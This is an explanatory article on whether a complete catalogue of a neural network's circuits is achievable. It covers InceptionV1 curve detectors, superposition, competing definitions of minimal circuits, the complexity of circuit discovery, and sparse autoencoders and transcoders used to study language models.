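# Cataloguing the circuits of a neural network: what would make the list complete, correct and useful

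## Circuits, catalogues and the reasons for making one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network reaches its outputs by studying its parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it does well on its examples. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so those numbers are all that researchers have to work from. Some researchers hope to go through them systematically and write down what each part of the network does. They use the word *circuit* for a set of parts and the connections among them that together carry out some function. A *catalogue* lists a network's circuits or parts, along with what each does and the evidence for it.

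The idea developed at OpenAI, in work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that assigns photographs to categories such as dog breeds. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a small group could consider looking at every one.

### The parts of a network

A *neuron* is one of the units in the layers between a network's input and its output. For any given input it produces a single number, its *activation*. To get that number the network multiplies each activation in the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative:

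activation = max(0, constant + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every image.

InceptionV1 builds its circle-detecting neurons largely from curve detectors, each of which responds to an arc facing one way. As a made-up example, suppose a circle detector has a constant of −3 and a weight of 1 from each of four curve detectors, which cover the left, right, top and bottom of its patch of the image. When all four arcs are present at strength 1, the total is 1 and the circle detector fires. If one arc is missing, the total is 0 and it does not fire. The five neurons and the four weights are a circuit, and "fires when four arcs close into a circle" describes what it does. The real network applies each neuron at every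 position in the image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. It also has many weak connections alongside the strong ones.

Researchers test whether a part matters by *ablation*, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. They set the contribution to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. Chris Olah's 2020 conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give an example from InceptionV1. Without the neuron that detects an animal's head and neck facing right, the network misclassifies animals that face right.

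Language models also have *attention heads*, which InceptionV1 lacks. At each word of a text, a head gives every earlier word a share of its attention and brings over information from the words with the largest shares. One well-known type, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and passes on whatever came after it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. Like neurons, heads can belong to circuits.

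A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations on one image are a point in a 500-dimensional space, and researchers often take a feature to be a direction in that space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron. It has been hard to define the term more firmly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah argues that defining features as properties people can articulate excludes any that humans do not understand, while counting any function of the input as a feature admits arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". He prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's representation breaks down into. On that view, a catalogue could contain correct entries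 that nobody can describe well.

### The proposal of 2020

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron of a network and its connections. Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. The essay proposed working more like early cell biologists with microscopes, and based this proposal on three claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and people can understand them, that weights connect features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, which the essay called universality.

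Olah and his co-authors described their claims as speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their own last claim, universality, had the least evidence. They had seen curve detectors and one other type of low-level detector in four families of image network (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG and ResNet), and they called this evidence anecdotal. Universality matters to anyone planning a catalogue because, if it holds in a strong form, there could be something like a periodic table of visual features, and work on one network would carry over to the next. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important networks and study each from scratch.

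One reason to study a network's small parts, even when the interesting questions concern the whole, is that no one can test the network on every possible image. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network will do on all of them. Olah compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the binary code, the activations as the machine's memory, and neurons or features as the variables. A reader cannot understand a line like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, we cannot understand a weight without knowing what the neurons at its two ends respond to, so the neurons have to be studied first.

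Another reason for making a catalogue is that researchers who work from the top down can easily find what they expect. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes a researcher who looks for a dog-head detector by training a simple classifier on a layer's activations. The classifier will succeed even if the layer has no such detector, because detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well. Claims about small circuits are easier to check, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Olah hopes that people could then trace claims about larger behaviour back to such circuits, much as a programmer can, with effort, trace a program back to machine instructions. He also hopes that a complete set of features would give safety researchers something to enumerate when they want to say what a model will never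 do.

### What the team listed

In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons were understood "quite well". In the early layers the share was about 80 per cent. Both figures are shares of neurons, and both depend on the team's own judgement of when it had understood one. The team had also sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, such as edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and curve detectors. It devoted whole articles to some neurons but looked at many others for only a few minutes, and it regarded a number of the families as only convenient groupings.

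Anyone might have guessed some of the entries, but not others. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. Their purpose was unclear at first, but they made sense as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Deeper in the network, *Zoom In* describes a circuit for dog heads that runs across four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and then merges them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. *Zoom In* describes it as surprising that training found anything so orderly, when a network could have managed with a loose jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

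### An entry in full: neuron 3b:379

The team studied the ten curve detectors in layer 3b most closely. Its published work on one of them, neuron 379, shows what a carefully made catalogue entry contains.

An entry first names the circuit's parts. Here they are the curve detector itself, the line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the preceding layer that feed it, and the later neurons that use its output to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The weights from the simpler curve detectors to the main one form a visible pattern. When a simpler detector prefers an orientation similar to the main detector's, its positive weights lie along an arc, so the main detector responds to a short piece of the right curve at each point along a longer one. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

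The next part of an entry is a statement of function. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) split "detects curves" into four claims: the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them; it responds to curves of many radii, colours and textures; it has no meaningful second function; and together with the other curve detectors it covers every orientation. An entry can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. The wording of the function also matters. A neuron in the next layer looked like an upward-curve detector that behaved oddly until the team noticed that it was detecting the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

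The rest of the entry presents the evidence. The team generated images from scratch to excite the neuron as much as possible, and got curves every time, even when they set the procedure to produce varied images. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated photographs that excited the neuron, its response fell as the neighbouring detector's rose. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels matched the neuron's behaviour well when it activated strongly.

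The evidence is less clear for weak responses. The neuron fires in 11 per cent of cases, mostly faintly, and many of the images that produced faint responses contained no curve that Cammarata could see. When each response is weighted by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and had some evidence for this, since subtle curves often appeared when it traced what had excited the neuron in the doubtful images. But that tracing relies on the detectors one layer earlier, so it cannot distinguish a faint curve in the photograph from an early detector's false positive. The claim that the neuron has no second function is therefore the least secure of the four, and *Zoom In* allows for a rare secondary trigger and mentions many smaller weights whose role the team did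 not know.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the algorithm by using it to set the weights of a blank network by hand. The resulting curve detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the rebuilt network had around 50,000 parameters, chosen without looking at the original. This was feasible because much of the circuit consists of rotated copies of the same pattern, which Shah estimates cuts the amount to understand about fiftyfold. The copy did not handle colours and textures as the original does. The written account was therefore good enough to produce a working curve detector, and the shortfall gives a rough idea of how much of the original it left out.

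### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons would not yield an entry like that. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the team found no shared property that would explain this. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. They are hard to catalogue because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

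The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Zoom In* describes what looks like a case of it in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A feature stored along one of these nearly perpendicular directions slightly disturbs the others, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped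 the rest. When they were rare, it stored extra features in directions that were not perpendicular and used the cut-off at zero to filter out the interference. How far this applies to large language models is still disputed. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they exhibit strong superposition, while the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues had already observed that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in such models, which counts against using neurons as the entries of a catalogue.

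### Three questions for any catalogue

Even the list of ten curve detectors appears to be incomplete. The ten leave gaps in the range of orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues explained partly by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later reported additional curve detectors that fill such gaps. Earlier work had missed them because they do not show up in any single neuron.

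Even well-tested entries in the catalogue may be wrong. Neuron 3b:379, a curve detector, passed more tests than almost any other neuron, but *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve detectors as separate readings of one continuous structure, which would reduce ten entries to one.

A catalogue that is complete and correct may still not help anyone. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Its members added that a first glance had given them the basics, and that a glance is usually enough to find a family's main function. But large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features than that, so a catalogue of one could be too long for any person to read.

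## Deciding what a complete list would contain

How long a catalogue has to be depends on what it must cover. People who speak of finding *all* of a network's circuits can mean at least four things:

- every part of the network has a stated role;
- every behaviour on an agreed list, such as adding small numbers or recognising dogs, has an explanation;
- the network's behaviour on every possible input has an explanation;
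- the catalogue lets people predict the network's behaviour to a stated accuracy, for instance on 99.9 per cent of typical inputs.

A catalogue can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. The made-up circle detector, for example, has a constant of −3 and a weight of 1 from each of four curve detectors. The entry "fires when four arcs close into a circle" gives all five neurons a role and is right about any image in which each arc is either missing or at strength 1. But if an image contains only two very bold arcs, each at strength 2, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the same as for a full circle, so the neuron fires and the entry is wrong. If such images turn up once in 10,000, the entry still predicts whether the neuron fires 99.99 per cent of the time.

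Predictive accuracy alone can be a weak standard. If a neuron fires only on circles, and circles appear in one image in a thousand, then predicting that it never fires is right 99.9 per cent of the time but doesn't explain what makes it fire. Some researchers nevertheless aim directly for prediction, using mechanistic methods to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights without necessarily identifying any circuits.

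Which sense matters depends on what the catalogue is for. An engineer repairing a known fault needs an explanation of that one behaviour. Olah hopes to say what a model will never do, which requires an explanation that covers close to every possible input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, similarly distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on all inputs. Researchers usually find circuits by testing them on a dataset, which can only establish the local kind. Verification software can establish something in between, by proving that a circuit stays close to the network throughout a small region around each chosen input.

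### Too many subsets to list

Read literally, "all circuits" might mean every set of a network's parts. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers). Each head can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ sets of heads, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. A computer that checked a billion sets every second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to check them all.

Most researchers choose connections as well as parts, which makes the number of possible circuits far larger. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) puts the number of connections at around 10,000 for GPT-2 and around a million for Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model from Meta. The number of ways to choose a subset of 10,000 connections has more than 3,000 digits.

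A catalogue of circuits needs a rule for deciding which sets of a network's parts count as circuits. A list of every possible set would be nearly all useless entries. Requiring each set to reproduce some behaviour is not enough, because the whole network always passes that test, and so does any working circuit with a few idle parts added. The rule must specify how finely to divide the network, which behaviour to reproduce and how closely, what to put in place of the parts left out, and how small the circuit must be. Changing any of these can change the list. For example, some critics object to setting the missing parts to zero because those parts may never take that value in normal use, so the test may reveal little about how the circuit works inside the network.

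Researchers also define circuits differently. In much of the recent work on language models, a circuit is whatever part of the network reproduces the network's behaviour on a chosen task. For Olah and colleagues, who started from features, a circuit shows how the network builds one feature out of simpler ones, such as a car out of wheels and windows. They also found circuits that compute simple logic (AND, OR and XOR) over visual features.

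Researchers would produce different catalogues of the same network depending on whether they started from features or from tasks. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 would be a single entry in a catalogue of features, but pieces of it might appear in a separate entry for every dog breed in a catalogue of tasks. A catalogue of tasks would also omit any part of the network that serves none of the listed tasks. Starting from features avoids this problem, but the list then depends on which features researchers can recognise.

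### Several right answers

Even a precise rule can leave several circuits for one behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network small enough to check completely. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

The network's output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂.

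The six parts have 64 possible subsets, and 16 of them give the right output on all four possible inputs. Eight of the 16 contain v₁, both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The other eight leave out v₁ and contain exactly one part from each of those pairs. v₆ does nothing, so it can be included or left out in every case.

Asking for a minimal circuit narrows the choice, but by how much depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and his co-authors set out four versions:

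| Kind of minimality | What it requires | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | Even the whole network qualifies, because removing v₁ breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂ and v₃ together qualify, although v₂ and v₃ could both go at once |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | Five circuits qualify: v₁ alone, and four that pair v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅ |
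| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Only v₁ qualifies |

A common way to find circuits is to start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, as long as the output stays the same. Here that method removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any of the remaining five parts changes the output. It would report a five-part circuit for a task that v₁ can do alone.

A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. The following network, another made-up example, computes XOR with two neurons:

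A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

One person might describe this as logic, in which A is positive if at least one input is on, B is positive if both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". Another might describe it as arithmetic, in which A adds two binary digits, B is the carry, and subtracting twice the carry leaves the last digit of the sum. Both descriptions are right for all four inputs. An experiment could distinguish them by forcing B to zero when both inputs are on. The output is then 2, as the arithmetic description predicts, while the logical description predicts only that it will be positive. But researchers who record only whether the output is above zero would see no difference.

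Working in the other direction, by starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network, does not help. In the six-part network, "copy x₂" matches v₁, and "compute x₁, compute x₁ XOR x₂, then combine them" matches each of the four pairs. The search finds two algorithms in five places, and all five matches give exactly the right output.

Statisticians would say that the explanation is not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one explanation fits the evidence and meets the criteria. The redundancy in these examples is deliberate, and trained networks may have less of it, but other researchers have found circuits with little overlap that support the same task in a language model.

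If people want a catalogue in order to predict and control a network, two different accounts that both let them do so may both be good enough. The catalogue would have to allow for alternatives, and two teams could produce different catalogues of the same network without either being wrong. A working circuit is also easier to find when many circuits could do the same job, but we then learn less about how the network actually does that job by finding one of them.

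Anyone who wants to understand the network, and not only predict its behaviour, may prefer to add criteria until one explanation is left. In the toy network, choosing the smallest circuit leaves only v₁. An entry that lists only v₁ accounts for the network's behaviour on every possible input, but it gives no role to four other parts that matter. For example, it cannot explain why ablating v₂ in the full network, by setting it to zero, changes the output from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂.

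A stricter approach is to require an entry to pass several kinds of test. It might have to reproduce the output by itself and also predict what happens when someone removes a part of the full network. To do both, it would have to list v₁ to v₅ and explain that the last four cancel out. This entry is longer than "copies x₂", but it seems better for a catalogue because it would still be right after someone changed the network.

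### Where the list of tasks comes from

Researchers who organise a catalogue by task have to decide what the tasks are. "Addition" is a human idea, and they make it testable by collecting examples of it. The usual methods for finding a circuit then score how much each connection contributes to the answer on each example, and average the scores. They add the highest-scoring connections until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. Because the scores are averaged, these methods return one circuit even if the model uses different computations for different examples.

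Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it is false. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a model from Alibaba), along with four tasks: working out who received a gift, recalling which object was in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit as

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

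where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and the baseline is that preference with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

In Llama, a single circuit found by searching on an equal mix of addition and box-task data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. That is at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.60 on boxes. The separate circuits alone would suggest that the model handles the two tasks quite differently, because the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

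The mixed circuit's connections suggest that the search had put two circuits into one entry. Of those connections, 28 per cent appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the one for addition, 55 per cent only in the one for boxes, and 2 per cent in neither. Judged by its faithfulness scores alone, the mixed circuit would pass as a single mechanism that does both jobs.

A circuit found on one version of a task can also fail on another version. Rai and his co-authors wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, for example by adding a third person, switching from active to passive sentences, or replacing names with letters. They checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Among 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions in 43 cases, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. In Qwen, for instance, the circuit for saying what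 is in the first box listed scored 0.93 on its own examples but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, though the two seem like the same task.

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve more than one mechanism. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one circuit may include the other. Even in the seven pairs, the two circuits shared a median of 45 per cent of the connections found in either, compared with about 55 per cent for the other pairs. Some changes of wording did not matter, since all nine comparisons between variants of the repeated-sequence task worked in both directions.

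The proposed method, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the examples before searching for circuits. In the tested version, a program records which connections contribute most on each example, groups examples with similar connections, and then finds one circuit per group. The program receives no information about which task an example came from. For GPT-2, it divided a mixture of gift sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing examples from only one of the two tasks.

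The results within tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, the program kept the variants largely apart. In four of these pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a fainter division. Random groups produced such a division in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the program did not consistently do better than random grouping. It may therefore be useful for finding large differences in mechanism, but there is little evidence so far that it can find subtle ones.

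The method also leaves several choices to people. Someone has to collect the examples, and the method cannot find a group for a behaviour that is missing from them. In the tests within tasks, the researchers set the number of groups themselves because their automatic rule had split the data too finely. Someone also has to name each group by working out what its examples have in common, and Rai and his co-authors leave open what to do when that is hard to describe. A group may match one mechanism and still mean nothing to a reader, but replacing it with a familiar heading such as "addition" may lump several mechanisms together.

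### How hard the search is

Once researchers have chosen the parts, the behaviour and the test, they still have to find the circuits. Adolfi and colleagues studied how quickly this work grows with network size in multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons. Language models also contain such layers, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits among their neurons.

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such method unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved it either way.

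Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network is NP-hard, even for a single known input. The proof uses the well-known problem of deciding, from a record of who knows whom, whether some group of k people all know one another. From any such record, we can build a network with an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. The neuron for a pair fires only if the neurons for both people fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire.

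If k is 3, the output neuron needs three active pairs. A circuit of eight neurons can provide them only if it consists of the input, the output, three people and the three pairs among them, so finding the circuit means finding three people who all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore solve the puzzle quickly for any k, but no such method is known. The network in this proof has at most four layers, however many people there are, so the difficulty remains even in shallow networks.

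Adolfi and her or his co-authors' other results depend on what one asks for:

| What researchers ask for | On known inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete, which most theorists believe is harder |
| A circuit of any size, with one part known to be essential to it | Tractable | Open |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
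| A small set that shares a neuron with every circuit able to reproduce the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Open |
| The number of small circuits that reproduce the output | #P-complete, at least as hard as NP | #P-hard |

The last row means that even counting the entries in a complete list is intractable in general. Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help much. For the small circuits in the first row, no fast method can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms.

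NP-hardness alone doesn't establish exactly how slow the best method must be, so theorists often estimated this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a faster method. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Any lower bound on the time needed to find circuits has lost that support if it relied on the hypothesis.

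The NP-hardness results above still stand because they did not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They include the finding about shallow networks, which assumes only that P and NP differ. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, even in shallow networks, the search time grows as a power of the network's size, and that this power rises with the size of the circuit sought. This result relies on a separate conjecture, that FPT and W[1] are different classes of problem. The refutation does not disprove that conjecture, but it removes one argument for it, which was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it. The new algorithm also does not make circuits easier to find in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

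All these hardness results concern the worst case, so trained networks could still have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail outside the data used to find them. They see more promise in setting less demanding goals. When the inputs are known, many of the hard problems can be translated into logic problems like 3-SAT, for which good software exists. Researchers can also check whether a behaviour survives removing any combination of parts from a small group, since ten parts have only 1,024 combinations.

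Quasi-minimal circuits are even easier to find. A network works with all its parts and fails with none, so removing them one at a time, in any order, must break it at some point. The parts present just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, repeatedly halving the range of possible breaking points finds this circuit in about eight tests, while going through the heads one at a time takes 144. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to find a locally minimal circuit grows with the square of the number of parts, which is on the order of 20,000 for 144 heads.

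Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A method that removes one component at a time is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which reproduce the behaviour on the test data but can contain many parts that do nothing. A catalogue made this way would list circuits that work but are larger than necessary.

Much of the difficulty comes from choosing among sets of parts. A catalogue with one entry for each part avoids that choice, and would need 144 entries for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. But it is useful only if each part makes sense on its own, and polysemantic neurons do not.

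## Choosing neurons or learned features as the entries

Researchers who catalogue a network part by part have mostly used either neurons or learned features as the entries. Neurons are already in the network, so the list has a fixed length and requires no extra training. Learned features come from a second network, which researchers train to find directions in the activations that are easier to interpret. Many language model researchers switched to learned features in 2023, and in 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons.

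In a language model, the neurons sit in *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers*, which alternate with layers of attention heads. Both kinds of layer read from a running total called the *residual stream* and add their results to it. The residual stream holds one list of numbers for each *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and the 32 MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total.

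### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They thought superposition was the likely reason, and at first hoped to train models without it. They made the neurons fire less often, in the extreme case only one at a time. Allowing only one active neuron rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

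Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one, because the second meaning can reduce the model's prediction error. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss would be the same if A shared the neuron with C or D instead of B, so the pairing could be arbitrary.

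Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the design of language models would not produce neurons that each respond to a single concept. They therefore left the model unchanged and trained a second network to decompose its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations on each token as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list, which researchers call a dictionary. Each entry is a feature with a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that changes from token to token. If x is the list of activations, the first half of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, works out the strengths:

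fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ·x means multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. A negative bᵢ acts as a threshold that keeps the feature off most of the time. The second half, the *decoder*, uses the strengths to build an approximation of the original activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to make the following as small as possible, on average over a very large number of tokens (8 billion samples in Bricken's case):

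loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

This version assumes that every direction has length 1. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the *sparsity penalty*, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the neurons.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features: "San Francisco" in the direction (1, 0), "restaurants" in the direction (0, 1), and "San Francisco restaurants" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). On some token the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can reproduce them exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, totalling 2.8. The third can do so alone with a strength of 2. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.56 for the pair and 0.40 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

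Training also tends to make that feature slightly too weak, because lowering its strength from 2 to 1.9 reduces the penalty by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 in squared error. The reconstruction is then (1.14, 1.52), and the missing (0.06, 0.08) is the *residual error*. Residual error also comes from anything the network represents that the dictionary has no entry for.

The example is also a reason not to read a dictionary as a direct list of what the network represents. Even if the network stores the city and the restaurants only as two separate properties, the autoencoder would still do better by listing the combination.

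### What the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet left out

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known attempt to do this at scale, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and monuments. As with the curve detector 3b:379, the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted the strong responses much better than the weak ones.

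Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features therefore cover one layer's activations and leave up to 35 per cent of the variance without an entry. The importance of this gap depends on what the missing part does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits would require inserting several, which could make the predictions worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point in reply, but noted that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well and guessed that autoencoders could be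 useful anyway.

A dictionary of learned features can lack entries for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They also found that concepts mentioned more often were more likely to have their own feature. As a rough rule, a dictionary with ten million working features would probably lack one for anything mentioned less than once in ten million tokens.

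Simply making the dictionary larger was an inefficient way to fill the gaps, because many of the extra features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features still working | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
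| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, but they thought that finding all the features in every layer with the methods they had would take much more computing power than training the model.

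### Why the list of features has no natural end

The last column of the table shows *feature splitting*. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, some of the new entries are for things the smaller one missed, but others divide an existing entry. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in their one-layer model, for which they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

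The sparsity penalty favors this. In the San Francisco example, activating one entry for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than activating one for each property, and a larger dictionary has room for more combinations. Splitting can also damage the remaining entries. In what researchers call *absorption*, a feature for words beginning with S may stop firing on "short" if the dictionary gains a separate feature for that word. The description "begins with S" would then have exceptions that readers couldn't guess from it.

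No dictionary size suits every purpose. One entry is enough to find out whether a model recognises base64 at all, and three would be a nuisance, but someone who wants to know how the model decodes base64 may need three, or thirty. There is therefore no size at which the makers of a catalogue of learned features could say that they had listed everything, whereas a catalogue of neurons is complete once it includes every neuron, whatever the quality of its entries.

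### Linking features into circuits

An autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in a network, but describing a circuit also requires explaining how earlier features produce later ones. A *transcoder* helps do this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers can then replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one, so a property that the network carries through ten layers may need only one entry in the catalogue.

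In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how a model reaches its answer on a single prompt. They run the model on the prompt, record its attention patterns, and hold them fixed. They can then calculate the effect of one active feature on another by multiplying and adding, and each effect becomes a connection in the graph. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. When Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph connected features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to "Austin".

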